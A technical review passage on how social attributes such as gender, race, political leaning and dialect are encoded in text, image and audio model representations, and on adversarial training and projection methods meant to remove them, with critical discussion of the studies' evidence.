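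The single number mainly separated female words from all others, while information about male words stayed spread over the rest of the vector. The researchers link this to earlier evidence that language models treat male as the default and predict a feminine word only after explicit cues for it.

Distinguishing "son" from "daughter" is part of knowing English, but associating "nurse" or "engineer" with a gender is bias. Van der Wal and colleagues fitted a linear boundary between clearly feminine and masculine words, took the direction $g$ perpendicular to it, and computed $g \cdot w$ for the vectors $w$ of 54 occupations. The method is mixed because a trained classifier supplies the direction, but an occupation's score measures association. The average bias grew fastest in the first half of the first pass through the training data, when the best predictor of an occupation's bias was how often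 the word appeared. Later, the scores correlated at about 0.4 with the shares of men and women in US occupations, although the model was never given those statistics.

They also used an association test with 276 sentence templates to check whether the bias reached the model's contextual vectors, which depend on the whole sentence. They compared the vector for a sentence such as "A janitor is playing the guitar" with the vectors for the same sentence about a man and about a woman, and took the difference between the two similarities as the bias. At the end of training, this measure had a correlation of 0.6 with the bias in the input vectors.

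To test whether the gender information in the input vectors caused the bias in the sentence test, they altered the vectors with iterative nullspace projection, which repeatedly trains a probe and deletes its direction, as in amnesic probing. Three rounds on the fully trained model greatly reduced the bias and hardly changed the model's perplexity, which is good evidence that the model used this information. From the fourth round on, the model got noticeably worse at predicting words. The method worked much less well on the copy from the end of the first pass, when gender information was still more spread out.

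One round of debiasing reduced the female bias of words like "nurse" in the input vectors but increased the male bias of words like "engineer". In the sentence test, it mostly reduced the male bias instead, and van der Wal and colleagues have no satisfying explanation for the reversal. Reducing both biases took more than two rounds.

The LSTM is tiny compared with current models, and transformers have replaced LSTMs. The researchers expect large models to have passed the stage where gender becomes concentrated, because gendered words are so common. Biases that depend on rarer words may be spread out even in large models, which would make them harder to remove cleanly.

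### Political leaning

Since 2025 several researchers have trained probes for political leaning. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, prompted three open models with about 7 billion parameters each (Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna) to generate a statement by each of 552 American politicians. These were the members of the 116th Congress and the president. The researchers labeled each politician with a DW-NOMINATE score, which political scientists calculate from voting records on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

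The probes took their input from attention heads, the parallel components that bring in information from other words. Llama 2 has 1,024 of them, and each got its own probe. With $x_i$ as a head's output for politician $i$ and $y_i$ as the politician's score, training chose the weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\sum_i (y_i - \theta \cdot x_i)^2 + \lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The second term keeps the weights small, so the probe is less likely to fit noise. Kim and colleagues trained on half of the politicians, tested on the other half, and then swapped the halves.

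In Llama 2, the best head's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.854 with the true scores, and the other two models came within 0.01 of that. Nonlinear probes did about as well. When the researchers prompted Llama 2 to write like various news outlets, the probes trained on politicians also predicted published ratings of the outlets' slant, with a correlation of about 0.8.

Party membership alone could account for most of the 0.85 correlation, so it is weaker evidence of a fine-grained representation of ideology than it appears. If two parties are of equal size and their scores do not overlap, a probe that separates them perfectly but orders the members of each party at random would have a rank correlation of 0.75. If it also ordered members within each party with a correlation of $r$, the overall correlation would be $0.75 + 0.25r$. On these assumptions, 0.854 implies an $r$ of about 0.42,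 so the probe does capture differences within the parties, but only modestly.

Nourji (2026), in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with two newer models and added the European Parliament of 1999 to 2004. A further control used the names of the American politicians in a task with no political content, which was to reverse the letters of the name. These are the rank correlations for the best head:

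| Prompt | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement by a US politician, 2019 | 0.854 | 0.881 | 0.833 |
| Reverse the letters of a US politician's name | 0.771 | 0.682 | 0.692 |
| Statement by a member of the European Parliament, 1999 | 0.415 | 0.667 | 0.458 |

Much of the signal evidently comes from the name. The probes detect that the model has learned who is who in American politics, but this isn't evidence that its own answers lean left or right.

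Three US Congresses from about the same years gave 0.80 to 0.87, so the age of the data does not explain the weaker European result. Nourji suggests that members of the European Parliament appear less often in English training text. The Parliament also has many political groups, so a probe gains less from a simple split into two camps. Mostly the same heads were the most predictive for Congress and for the European Parliament (the two rankings correlated at 0.85 to 0.92), so the models seem to encode the two systems in similar places.

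Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, trained linear probes on Llama 3.1's vectors for 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. The AUC for predicting the author's party was close to chance in the first layers, passed 0.92 by layer 14 of 32, and was 0.935 at layer 18 in cross-validation. The two parties' scores were 1.94 standard deviations apart, which would allow about 83% correct guesses if they followed bell curves. When Tam asked the model directly for the author's party, it was right 64.4% of the time. A probe can also score higher by recognising individual politicians' habits, unless cross-validation keeps all of a person's tweets in the same fold.

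Tam then altered the vectors along the probe's direction while the model completed 150 political prompts. A push one way led the model to complete "Medicare for All would" with praise for universal coverage, while a push the other way led it to call the plan a nightmare for taxpayers. The direction therefore affects what the model writes, but the effect does not always match the direction's label. In one of the five examples Tam shows, a push to the right produced opposition to repealing Obamacare. In another, a push to the left produced an apparently invented quotation in which Barack Obama condemned enlarging the Supreme Court.

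It is uncertain how well such a direction carries over to other tasks. Nourji reports that Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, found that a direction learned from American politicians helped detect bias but did not help simulate voters' preferences. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) uses several political dimensions instead of one. Its linear probes stayed accurate on unfamiliar data, while directions for a single left–right axis became less effective.

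The studies agree more on where in the network political information appears. Kim and colleagues found their best heads mainly in the middle layers. *Persona Perspectives* (2026), which asked models to adopt liberal and conservative viewpoints, reports that consistent differences formed only after the network's halfway point. It built its directions by averaging the differences between ten pairs of opposed words, without training a classifier.

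### Dialect, religion and other identities

In *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models* (2026), Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer trained linear and nonlinear probes for a much wider range of groups, using eight datasets and the last-layer vectors of eleven families of language models. They scored the probes by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect probe. For a probe that guesses at random, the score equals the group's share of the examples, so a low score for a rare group can still be better than chance.

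| Dataset | What the labels mark | Linear probe, lowest to highest family |
|---|---|---|
| Bias in Bios | Gender, from pronouns | 0.97–1.00 |
| WinoQueer | Group in a stereotyped statement | 0.99–1.00 |
| StereoSet | Group in a stereotyped statement | 0.54–0.99 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Group in a stereotyped statement | 0.24–0.80 |
| TwitterAAE | African-American English | 0.50–0.94 |
| Jigsaw | Any group the text mentions | 0.16–0.60 |
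| SBIC | Group that hate speech targets | 0.08–0.31 |
| ImplicitHate | Group that hate speech targets | 0.11–0.23 |

The near-perfect scores for gender are less impressive than they look because the labels come from pronouns. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained a classifier on biographies without pronouns or first names, and it was right only 68% of the time.

Nonlinear probes did negligibly worse than linear ones on average, but better on the tweets and on Jigsaw, the largest dataset. Schröder and colleagues conclude that linear probes should be the first choice, and they suspect that inconsistent labels explain part of the poor results on hate speech.

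The dialect results are uneven. OpenAI's embedding models generally scored best elsewhere, but their probes did no better than chance at detecting whether a tweet was in African-American English. Training did not converge for several other model families. Schröder and colleagues suggest that dialect information may be lost before the last layer. Earlier layers could still contain it, and the networks that Elazar and Goldberg trained on tweets did leak it.

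StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs include religious groups, and CrowS-Pairs also covers nationality. Hai and Li's probes for religion, described earlier, were perfect on sentences that named the religion. All of these probes test whether a model distinguishes texts *about* different groups, not whether it can infer a writer's religion or nationality. Probes for a chatbot user's attributes come closer to testing that.

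### Image models, trained and untrained

For images, the main tool is iEAT, an association test that Steed and Caliskan adapted from one for word vectors. In *A study on the distribution of social biases in self-supervised learning*, Sirotkin, Carballeira and Escudero-Viñolo (2022) ran 39 versions of it on eleven self-supervised models. All eleven used the ResNet-50 architecture and learned from the same photographs, so they differed mainly in their training task. Some learned to predict how far a picture had been rotated or where a fragment belonged, and others learned to sort pictures into clusters. Contrastive models learned to give altered copies of a picture similar vectors, and most also learned to give different pictures dissimilar vectors.

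At a significance threshold of 0.01, the rotation model showed no biases in its final vectors, one of the clustering models showed 2, and the contrastive models showed 8 to 12. A comparison of five contrastive models with five others gave a p-value of 0.045, which is weak evidence that contrastive models are more biased because many of the 39 tests overlap. One non-contrastive model, which predicts the relative position of fragments, was also among the most biased. More accurate models were not consistently more biased.

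Sirotkin and colleagues also ran the tests on three untrained copies of the network with random weights. These copies could not have learned a stereotype, yet they showed 13 of the biases. The researchers suspected that simple features of the test pictures were responsible. They shuffled the pixels in the pictures for the target groups, which destroys every shape but keeps the distribution of pixel values, and 11 of the 13 biases remained. For example, the pleasant pictures have brighter pixels than the unpleasant ones, and the pictures of lighter skin have brighter pixels than those of darker skin.

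The two associations that disappeared both concerned gender and career. With the original pictures, the untrained networks associated men with career and women with family at an effect size of 0.62, the same value that Steed and Caliskan found in iGPT. Some feature of these photographs other than brightness must explain this, since the association vanished when the pixels were moved. iGPT is very different from the untrained networks, so it may still have learned the stereotype, but an effect of this size is not sufficient evidence that it did.

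Trained models resembled each other most in the early layers. Four of the five biases detected after the second block, at the 0.01 threshold, were related to race and common to all models. Deeper layers differed more with the training task. Differences in bias between layers can matter when choosing which one to build on. In one contrastive model, the last two sets of vectors differed by 0.01 percentage points in classification accuracy but by 9% in the total strength of their biases.

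*A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers* applied the same kind of association test to transformers, which had by then become standard for images. It compares discriminative models, which learn to match views of the same picture, with generative models, which learn to fill in missing parts. In three of its fifteen tests, the effect sizes were:

| Model | Type | Men–career, women–family | Others more pleasant than Arab-Muslims | European Americans more pleasant than Native Americans |
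|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | Discriminative | 0.38 | 1.20 | 0.84 |
| MoCo | Discriminative | 1.41 | 1.02 | −0.66 |
| MSN | Discriminative | 0.14 | 1.24 | 0.60 |
| BEiT | Generative | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.28 |
| iGPT | Generative | 0.22 | 0.84 | −1.32 |
| MAE | Generative | 0.59 | 0.55 | −1.15 |

All the models except MoCo learned from the same collection of images, yet the last column has both positive and negative scores. The paper's text cites MAE and MoCo as an example of opposite biases towards Native Americans, but both scores are negative. DINO and iGPT are a better example. Since they share their training data, the data alone cannot explain the difference.

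All six models agree in the other two columns, and the researchers infer that these biases come from the training data. Their agreement doesn't show this, because all six were also tested on the same pictures, and the untrained ResNets had shown both associations too. Testing a randomly initialized copy of each transformer would have helped to distinguish the explanations.

The discriminative models showed fewer significant biases on average than the generative ones. This is consistent with the high counts for contrastive models in the ResNet study, which included no generative models. Larger models also had smaller effects on average. The mean absolute effect size fell from 0.78 in the smallest iGPT to 0.53 in the largest. For MAE it fell from 0.74 to 0.63, but most of that drop came from a single test, on body weight.

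The researchers then tried to reduce gender bias by training three of the models for one more pass on 159,393 new images. They made these by using an image generator to replace men with women and women with men in photographs. The bias in the career test fell from 0.65 to 0.45 in BEiT, barely changed in MoCo, and rose from 0.59 to 0.64 in MAE.

### Singers' gender and language in music models

A concept activation vector is the weight vector $w$ of a linear probe, treated as the direction of a concept such as "female voice". Gebhardt, Kuhle and Bektur (2025) report in *Beyond Genre* that speech researchers had used these vectors mainly to study accent bias in English. Gebhardt and colleagues applied them to singers to find out whether models confuse a song's genre with the singer's gender or language.

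They compared four models. MERT and MuQ learned from music without human labels. MuQ-MuLan extends MuQ with training on pairs of music and text. Whisper is a speech recogniser that learned from 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts, so it is not strictly self-supervised. Developers often use its vectors in music systems, though. They obtained 30-second previews of 22,168 songs with information about the lead singer, and added 251 songs to fill gaps. They trained each probe on equal numbers of songs with and without the attribute within each genre, so that genre alone would not reveal the attribute.

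For each genre they then calculated the share of test songs that fell on the "female" side of the probe's boundary:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[w \cdot x_i + b > 0]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 for each song that meets the condition and 0 otherwise. If half of the songs have female singers, an unbiased probe should score 0.5. In an invented example, the probe labels 70% of the women in metal and 10% of the men as female, so its score is (0.70 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.40. A score below 0.5 means that the probe labels women in that genre as male more often than it labels men as female.

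The probes for female voices were more than 80% accurate on average in every model except MuQ-MuLan. MERT's scores were well below 0.5 for metal, rock and hip-hop and above 0.5 for electronic music, R&B and soul, in line with common stereotypes. MERT's score for classical music was strongly negative, while the other three models' scores were positive. MuQ-MuLan mostly deviated in the same direction as MuQ, but much more strongly. Gebhardt and colleagues attribute the larger deviations to MuQ-MuLan's training on text, which may reinforce cultural associations.

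Part of these differences may reflect how accurate the probes were. On a balanced test, a genre's score cannot differ from 0.5 by more than the probe's error rate in that genre, so a perfect probe must score 0.5 for every genre. Whisper's probe for Portuguese was almost perfect, and its scores were close to 0.5 for nearly all genres. The researchers take this as a sign that Whisper separates language from musical style, but a probe that accurate would score close to 0.5 anyway. MuQ-MuLan's gender probe was less accurate, so its scores could deviate more. The direction of a deviation is still informative, but comparing its size between models requires knowing the probes' accuracy as well.

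MERT's scores for Portuguese were high for Latin American and Brazilian music, as one would expect, but highest for hip-hop. Nearly all deviations for gender were statistically significant, but the test used 500 probes trained on overlapping samples of the same songs, so even a small, stable deviation would be significant.

Gebhardt and colleagues then corrected a ranking. They trained a probe for hip-hop on MuQ-MuLan's vectors and used it to rank hip-hop songs, half of them by women. Men dominated the top half of the ranking. They then mixed the hip-hop direction with the direction for female voices:

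$$w_{\text{adjusted}} = (1-\lambda)\,w_{\text{hip-hop}} + \lambda\,w_{\text{female}}$$

The share of men in the top half fell almost linearly as $\lambda$ increased, and subtracting the direction for male voices had a similar effect. Many of the songs labelled "male" that still ranked high had female singers, which suggests the probe had captured the voice well.

The formula guarantees some of the success, since at $\lambda = 1$ it ranks songs by how female the voice sounds and ignores whether they are hip-hop. All the songs in the test were hip-hop, so it could not measure how well the adjusted direction still separates hip-hop from other genres. A music service would need to know that before using the adjusted direction.

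### Two datasets that should be interchangeable

While the correction for hip-hop changed only the classifier, Wang, Richard and McFee (2023) changed the vectors in *Transfer Learning and Bias Correction with Pre-trained Audio Embeddings*. The attribute they wanted to remove was which dataset a recording came from, but the same method could apply to a social attribute.

Researchers trained classifiers to recognise ten instruments in recordings from two collections, IRMAS and OpenMIC, using vectors from three audio models. OpenL3 is self-supervised, while VGGish and YAMNet were trained on labelled sounds. The classifiers did well on new recordings from the collection they were trained on and worse on the other collection. The drop was largest with OpenL3's vectors, where AUC fell by up to 12.7 points.

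To find the difference between the collections, Wang and colleagues used linear discriminant analysis. Like a linear probe, it learns from labelled examples, and it finds the direction $w$ that best separates the two groups' averages relative to the spread within each group. They measured the cosine between $w$ and each instrument classifier's direction. A large value means that the classifier partly relies on what distinguishes the collections. With $w$ scaled to length 1, they then deleted that direction from every vector $x$:

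$$x_P = (I - ww^\top)\,x$$

This subtracts the part of $x$ that lies along $w$ and keeps the rest. They also tried deleting one direction per genre, and first expanding the vectors with a nonlinear map to four times their length, so that a linear method could remove some nonlinear differences. The table gives the AUC in percent on OpenMIC, with a separate direction deleted for each instrument:

| Training and correction | VGGish | OpenL3 | YAMNet |
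|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on OpenMIC | 87.95 | 87.16 | 89.74 |
| Trained on IRMAS | 83.81 | 80.13 | 85.47 |
| Trained on IRMAS, direction deleted | 83.85 | 80.38 | 85.47 |
| Trained on IRMAS, nonlinear map only | 83.67 | 81.23 | 84.56 |
| Trained on IRMAS, map and deletion | 83.78 | 81.79 | 84.76 |

The best result is OpenL3's gain of 1.66 points, of which 1.11 came from the nonlinear map without deletion. Linear deletion alone recovered a quarter of a point out of seven. The map made OpenL3 worse in the opposite direction, from OpenMIC to IRMAS.

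Deleting a direction cannot correct some differences between the collections. IRMAS labels only the main instrument in each recording, while OpenMIC labels all of them. The organs in IRMAS come from pop, rock and jazz, so they are probably electric, whereas OpenMIC's are mostly from classical music and more likely to be pipe organs. The data were also scarce, with 177 to 578 training examples per instrument for vectors of up to 1,024 numbers. Wang and colleagues warn that the method depends on a judgement that two populations should be equivalent for the task, and that this judgement may be wrong. Applying the method to social groups requires the same judgement.

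### What recurs, and who is missing

In both image studies, models trained on similar data for different tasks acquired different biases. This and the experiment with swapped genders suggest that balancing the data is unlikely to be enough to remove bias. In text, images and audio, some of the apparent bias or knowledge came from the test material: politicians' names, bright photographs, or the peculiarities of one collection. Studies detected this by testing models with random weights, using prompts that contained only a name, or testing on a second dataset, but few used more than one of these checks.

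These studies cover a narrow range of people. The gender probes and association tests allow for only two genders, and Gebhardt and colleagues say they had too few labelled songs by non-binary singers to include them. Their study covered English, French, Italian, Portuguese, Japanese, Spanish and German. Most of the political work concerns the United States, and the image tests use groups such as European Americans and Native Americans, taken from psychological tests with a largely American focus.

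For much of the world's music, the labels a probe would need barely exist. In *Who Gets Heard?*, Mehta, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) interviewed researchers and music professionals about AI and under-represented traditions, especially from the Global South, but did not test any model's vectors. They note that datasets often put very different traditions under labels such as "world" and rarely record a piece's region or cultural setting. MIDI, a common format for storing notes, is also designed around Western scales and rhythms, so it can lose microtonal music before a model processes it.

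The models studied are also a narrow selection. Most are open and have at most 8 billion parameters, because outside researchers need access to the internal vectors. Researchers outside the companies that built the strongest models of late 2026 know little about how those models encode the same attributes.

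## How does adversarial training try to hide an attribute, and what survives?

Adversarial training makes a probe part of the training process. A network learns its main task while a second classifier, the adversary, learns to predict the protected attribute from the network's vectors. Training also adjusts the network so that the adversary does worse.

The set-up has three parts. The encoder $h$ turns an input $x$ into a vector $h(x)$, the main-task classifier $c$ predicts the label $y$ from that vector, and the adversary $a$ predicts the attribute $z$ from the same vector. With $L$ as a loss that grows as predictions get worse, the two sides minimise

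$$\min_{a}\; L(a(h(x)), z) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_{h,\,c}\; L(c(h(x)), y) - \lambda\, L(a(h(x)), z)$$

Because of the minus sign, the encoder's score improves when the adversary's predictions get worse. The number $\lambda$ sets how much this counts relative to the main task.

### The gradient reversal layer

Standard training software minimises a single loss, but here the encoder and the adversary need to push the same loss in opposite directions. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, found a simple way to do this. They wanted a classifier trained on one kind of image, such as synthetic pictures, to work on another, so their adversary predicted which collection an image came from. They placed a "gradient reversal layer" between the encoder and the adversary. One training step goes as follows:

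1. The encoder computes a vector. The main classifier receives it directly and the adversary receives it through the reversal layer, which leaves it unchanged.
2. Both classifiers make predictions, and the software adds up their losses.
3. The software works backwards to find the gradients, meaning how much the loss would change with each weight. Both classifiers adjust their own weights to predict better.
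4. On its way back to the encoder, the adversary's gradient passes through the reversal layer, which multiplies it by $-\lambda$.

With learning rate $\mu$, the encoder's weights $\theta$ therefore change by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial \theta} - \lambda \frac{\partial L_z}{\partial \theta}\right)$$

where $L_y$ is the main-task loss and $L_z$ the adversary's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that increasing one weight would reduce the main-task loss at a rate of 0.5 and the adversary's loss at a rate of 0.2. At $\lambda = 1$ the combined gradient is $-0.5 + 0.2 = -0.3$, so the weight still increases and the vector reveals more about the attribute. At $\lambda = 3$ it is $-0.5 + 0.6 = +0.1$, and the weight decreases at the expense of the main task.

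### What a new attacker recovered

Elazar and Goldberg used this method on the DIAL tweets, with an LSTM encoder and small networks of 300 hidden units for the classifier and adversary. Without an adversary, a probe could predict race from the encoder's output with 64.5% accuracy on the balanced data. When they trained with an adversary, its accuracy soon dropped to about 50%, which is chance, and stayed there. It was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data, which suggests that the encoder had removed race completely.

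They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the attacker, on its vectors. The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary and used the same tweets, yet it predicted race with 56.0% accuracy. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, it reached 59.7%.

They found the same pattern when the task was to predict whether a tweet mentions another user. For gender and age, they used PAN16, a collection of tweets by 436 people. Annotators had looked up each person's gender and age group.

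| Main task | Attribute | Attacker, no adversary | Attacker, after adversary | Task accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

The adversary's own accuracy was around 50% in every case. Adversarial training removed more than half of the race leakage in the sentiment task but very little of the gender and age leakage.

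Accuracy also varied widely between tweets around the 56% average. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the sentiment experiment ten times and looked for development tweets on which at least nine of the ten attackers agreed. They found 946 out of about 10,000, and the attackers were right about 776 of them, or 82%. The correctly identified tweets included distinctive spellings such as "Naw", and their words tended to be rarer than those in tweets that split the attackers evenly. Elazar and Goldberg suggest that rare words appeared too seldom in training for the adversary to have much effect on their vectors. However, most of the leakage came from the recurrent part of the encoder, which combines the words.

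### Larger, heavier and more numerous adversaries

Elazar and Goldberg also tested tweets in which race correlated with sentiment, as it might in real data. They still trained and tested the attacker on balanced data, so that it could not guess race from sentiment alone. Leakage without an adversary rose to 73.5%. They then tried to strengthen the adversary in both versions of the data:

| Adversary | Attacker, balanced | Attacker, skewed | Sentiment accuracy, balanced and skewed |
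|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5% | 73.5% | 67.4%, 79.5% |
| One, 300 hidden units | 56.0% | 60.6% | 64.7%, 76.8% |
| One, 8,000 hidden units | 57.1% | 68.7% | 65.0%, 73.6% |
| One, $\lambda = 3$ | 60.2% | 62.0% | 65.8%, 71.5% |
| Two | 57.4% | 70.8% | 62.4%, 70.6% |
| Five | 54.8% | 58.6% | 63.8%, 71.5% |

None of the larger adversaries hid race better than the original one, although some hid gender and age better. At $\lambda = 5$, the sentiment classifier never exceeded 50% accuracy. Five adversaries with different random starting weights hid race best, but with ten, the model could not learn the main task. No setting worked best for every task, and none stopped the leakage completely.

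### Why an adversary at chance is weak evidence

Ganin and Lempitsky's use of the adversary's loss to measure what the vectors reveal is justified if the adversary is the best possible classifier for the current vectors. In practice, the encoder changes at every step and the adversary has to catch up. For example, an encoder might store race in one coordinate, with positive values for one group. Once the adversary has learned this, the encoder can flip the sign, then move the information to another coordinate while the adversary relearns. The adversary's accuracy could stay around 50% even though a new classifier trained on the vectors from any step would succeed. The attacker has an easier job than the adversary because the encoder no longer changes.

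This explanation for the gap is plausible, but Elazar and Goldberg, who call the gap surprising, did not establish its cause. They tried resetting the adversary's weights at intervals and giving it a head start, and neither helped. Another possible reason is that the adversary is only one classifier, so the encoder may keep the attribute in a form that this classifier misses.

*Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports the same problem. The adversary's predictions became less and less correlated with the attributes during training, but a separate logistic regression still recovered considerable signal about them. The paper suggests two possible causes, the adversary's limited capacity and correlation between the attributes and the prediction target. If an attribute correlates with the target, removing it also harms the main task,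 so even a perfect adversary might not remove it completely.

Theoretical guarantees do not ensure that adversarial training removes an attribute in practice. *FairITR* (2026) uses an adversary to make medical treatment recommendations independent of a sensitive attribute, and proves that they are independent at the global optimum of the training objective. But training a neural network does not normally come with proof that it has reached that optimum, and other researchers have proved that adversarial removal can fail even in simple settings.

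### Does the leakage carry over to other texts?

Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, questioned what the attackers had learned. Elazar was one of the co-authors. They repeated the gender and age experiments, then applied the trained attackers to other collections without retraining them. The table shows the attackers' accuracy with and without an adversary in the encoder's training:

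| Test texts | Age, without | Age, with | Gender, without | Gender, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAN16 tweets by held-out authors | 67.9% | 53.5% | 56.8% | 53.7% |
| Tweets by 100 other people | – | – | 50.9% | 52.6% |
| Another set of tweets | – | – | 51.6% | 50.7% |
| Blogs | 50.6% | 55.1% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Hotel reviews | 51.0% | 50.3% | 50.4% | 49.3% |

Outside PAN16, nearly all results were close to chance, even for encoders trained without an adversary. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the attackers relied on correlations specific to one sample, and that the measured bias would not affect decisions about new texts. They recommend testing attackers on new samples and in new domains.

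The recommendation is sound, but the conclusion goes further than the evidence. The experiment shows that an attacker trained on tweets fails on hotel reviews, not that the vectors for reviews contain no gender information. Gender may show up differently in those vectors, and a new attacker trained on reviews might succeed. The age result on held-out PAN16 authors can't come from recognising individual writers, although the test set may contain only a few dozen people.

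Barrett and colleagues did not retest race, so the 56.0% and 59.7% results stand, but those also come from a single collection. Barrett and colleagues say their findings do not show whether adversarial training works well or badly.

### The Adversarial Scrubber

In *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) trained the encoder to make the adversary uncertain. Their method, Adversarial Scrubber, pushes the adversary's predicted probabilities towards an even split. A reversed loss instead rewards the encoder for making the adversary confidently wrong, but if the adversary reliably predicts "man" for women and "woman" for men, the vectors still encode gender perfectly. They also tried penalising the probability of the correct answer. With two-valued attributes, this led the adversary to predict the opposite class,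 and a new probe could recover the attribute, so they used that penalty only on a dataset with three gender labels.

The scrubber is a two-layer network placed after BERT. After ordinary sentiment training on the DIAL tweets, the vectors leaked race at 81.2%, far more than those from Elazar and Goldberg's LSTM. Scrubbing cut this to 58.2%, while sentiment accuracy fell from 76.4% to 72.9%. On PAN16, gender leakage fell from 68.5% to 50.8% without hurting performance on the main task. The drop in race leakage is large because BERT leaked so much to begin with, but the remaining leakage is no smaller than what remained in the LSTM's vectors.

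The description length for race also rose by 65%, so race was harder to extract as well as predicted less accurately. The protection applied mainly to the scrubber's output. On BERT's output, one step earlier, a race probe still had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 69.7, compared with 58.2 after the scrubber. A company that stored or shared the earlier vectors would still expose the attribute.

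The results on *Bias in Bios* are less informative about the scrubber. The probe's F1 score for gender fell from 99.2 to 62.3 when BERT was trained on professions without an adversary, and scrubbing only lowered it further to 57.1. The reported F1 score for professions is 99.9, whereas BERT reached 86.9% accuracy on this dataset in *MABR* (Yin, Wang and Ling, 2025). The biographies in the earlier experiment may still have contained the job titles, which would make professions easier to predict.

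Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues prove that their method does not leak the attribute if the adversary is always optimal and training converges. Practical training cannot guarantee these conditions.

### Hiding the attribute within each class

An adversary given only the vector can also miss differences within a class. Error rates can therefore differ by race even when the vector contains no information about race, although Elazar and Goldberg argue in an appendix that this can't happen on their balanced data. Suppose a classifier labels as happy 90% of happy tweets and 10% of sad tweets by white authors, but 70% and 30% of those by Black authors. On the balanced data, it labels half of each group's tweets as happy, so its output alone gives no information about race, but the TPR gap is 20 points.

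A conditional adversary tests for the attribute among examples with the same label. Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional Adversarial Debiasing*, argue that this is the right target when the attribute correlates with the label in the training data but not in use. In the linear case, let a signal $S$ determine the label, $Y = kS$, and let the attribute be $Z = \alpha S + N$, where $N$ is independent noise. The best classifier outputs $kS$, whose covariance with the attribute is

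$$\text{Cov}(kS, Z) = k\alpha\,\text{Var}(S)$$

This is nonzero unless $\alpha = 0$, so an ordinary adversary penalises the best classifier. If we hold $Y$ fixed, $S$ is fixed too, and the output no longer varies with $Z$. A conditional adversary therefore does not penalise this classifier.

The experiment used small synthetic images of crosses and squares, in which shape and colour were correlated in the training data but not in the test data. A network trained to recognise shapes without debiasing was right 81.9% of the time. Four existing adversarial methods lowered this to between 73.6% and 77.1%, while three conditional versions raised it to between 84.0% and 85.4%. One of the four existing methods also gave the adversary the label, so doing that was not enough on its own to improve accuracy.

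The gains were smaller on photographs of cats and dogs. When 90% of the dogs had dark fur and 90% of the cats had light fur, accuracy rose from 77.3% to 79.1%. When fur colour matched species perfectly, the method made almost no difference (61.6% against 61.2%), because there was no variation within a class for it to use. Reimers and colleagues note that their assumptions often fail in questions of social fairness, where the attribute may also influence the outcome in real use.

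Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) show in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* that it matters whether an attribute is removed overall or within each label, using a removal method without an adversary. On one dataset, overall removal reduced the AUC of new probes from 0.77 to 0.52, almost chance. But among people with the same label, the probes still reached 0.79, slightly more than before removal. Removal within each label reduced that to 0.56. The main task's AUC was 0.90 with no removal, 0.89 with removal within each label, and 0.71 with overall removal.

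### Images, speech and the method in 2026

Gradient reversal is still in common use. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) applies it to gender, and *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) applies it to outlining objects in images. The segmentation system trains the adversary at five times the encoder's learning rate, which may help the adversary keep up with the changing vectors.

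In image classifiers, adversarial training can have little effect on accuracy at the main task. *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) tested adversarial debiasing of gender on three models, one built on CLIP, which learned from pairs of images and captions, and two that classify images using named concepts. Accuracy fell by 0.7% to 1.3%, though some gender leakage remained in all three.

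The survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) describes gradient reversal as the foundational adversarial strategy in speech. It notes that the standard version treats every moment of a recording alike, so it can miss cues concentrated in a few moments. Newer versions use attention to target those moments.

Adversarial training harmed the main task much more in a speech experiment from the same year. In *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings*, Olijslager, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained a self-supervised model to recognise whether two recordings come from the same speaker, with adversaries for gender, age and accent. As $\lambda$ rose from 1 to 5, a linear probe's accuracy for gender fell from 85.4% to 67.5%, and a nonlinear probe's fell from 77.7% to 70.0%. Over the same range, the AUC for recognising speakers fell from 0.743 to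 0.621. Even at the weakest setting, $\lambda = 0.2$, it was only 0.830. The nonlinear probes' performance on age and accent stayed about the same across all settings.

About 80% of the speakers are men, so always guessing "man" would be more accurate than the gender probes at $\lambda = 5$. But the researchers used training losses that correct for this imbalance, so an accuracy below 80% does not prove that gender is gone. The probe results printed for the two weakest settings are identical to those for the model without adversaries, which looks like a copying error.

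Yin and colleagues put gradient reversal at every layer of a text model and report smaller TPR gaps, but they did not test for leakage by training new attackers to predict race or gender. Their results may show fairer decisions, but they do not show whether the vectors still encode these attributes. Parikh and colleagues conclude from their experiments that most well-known removal methods leave demographic information behind.

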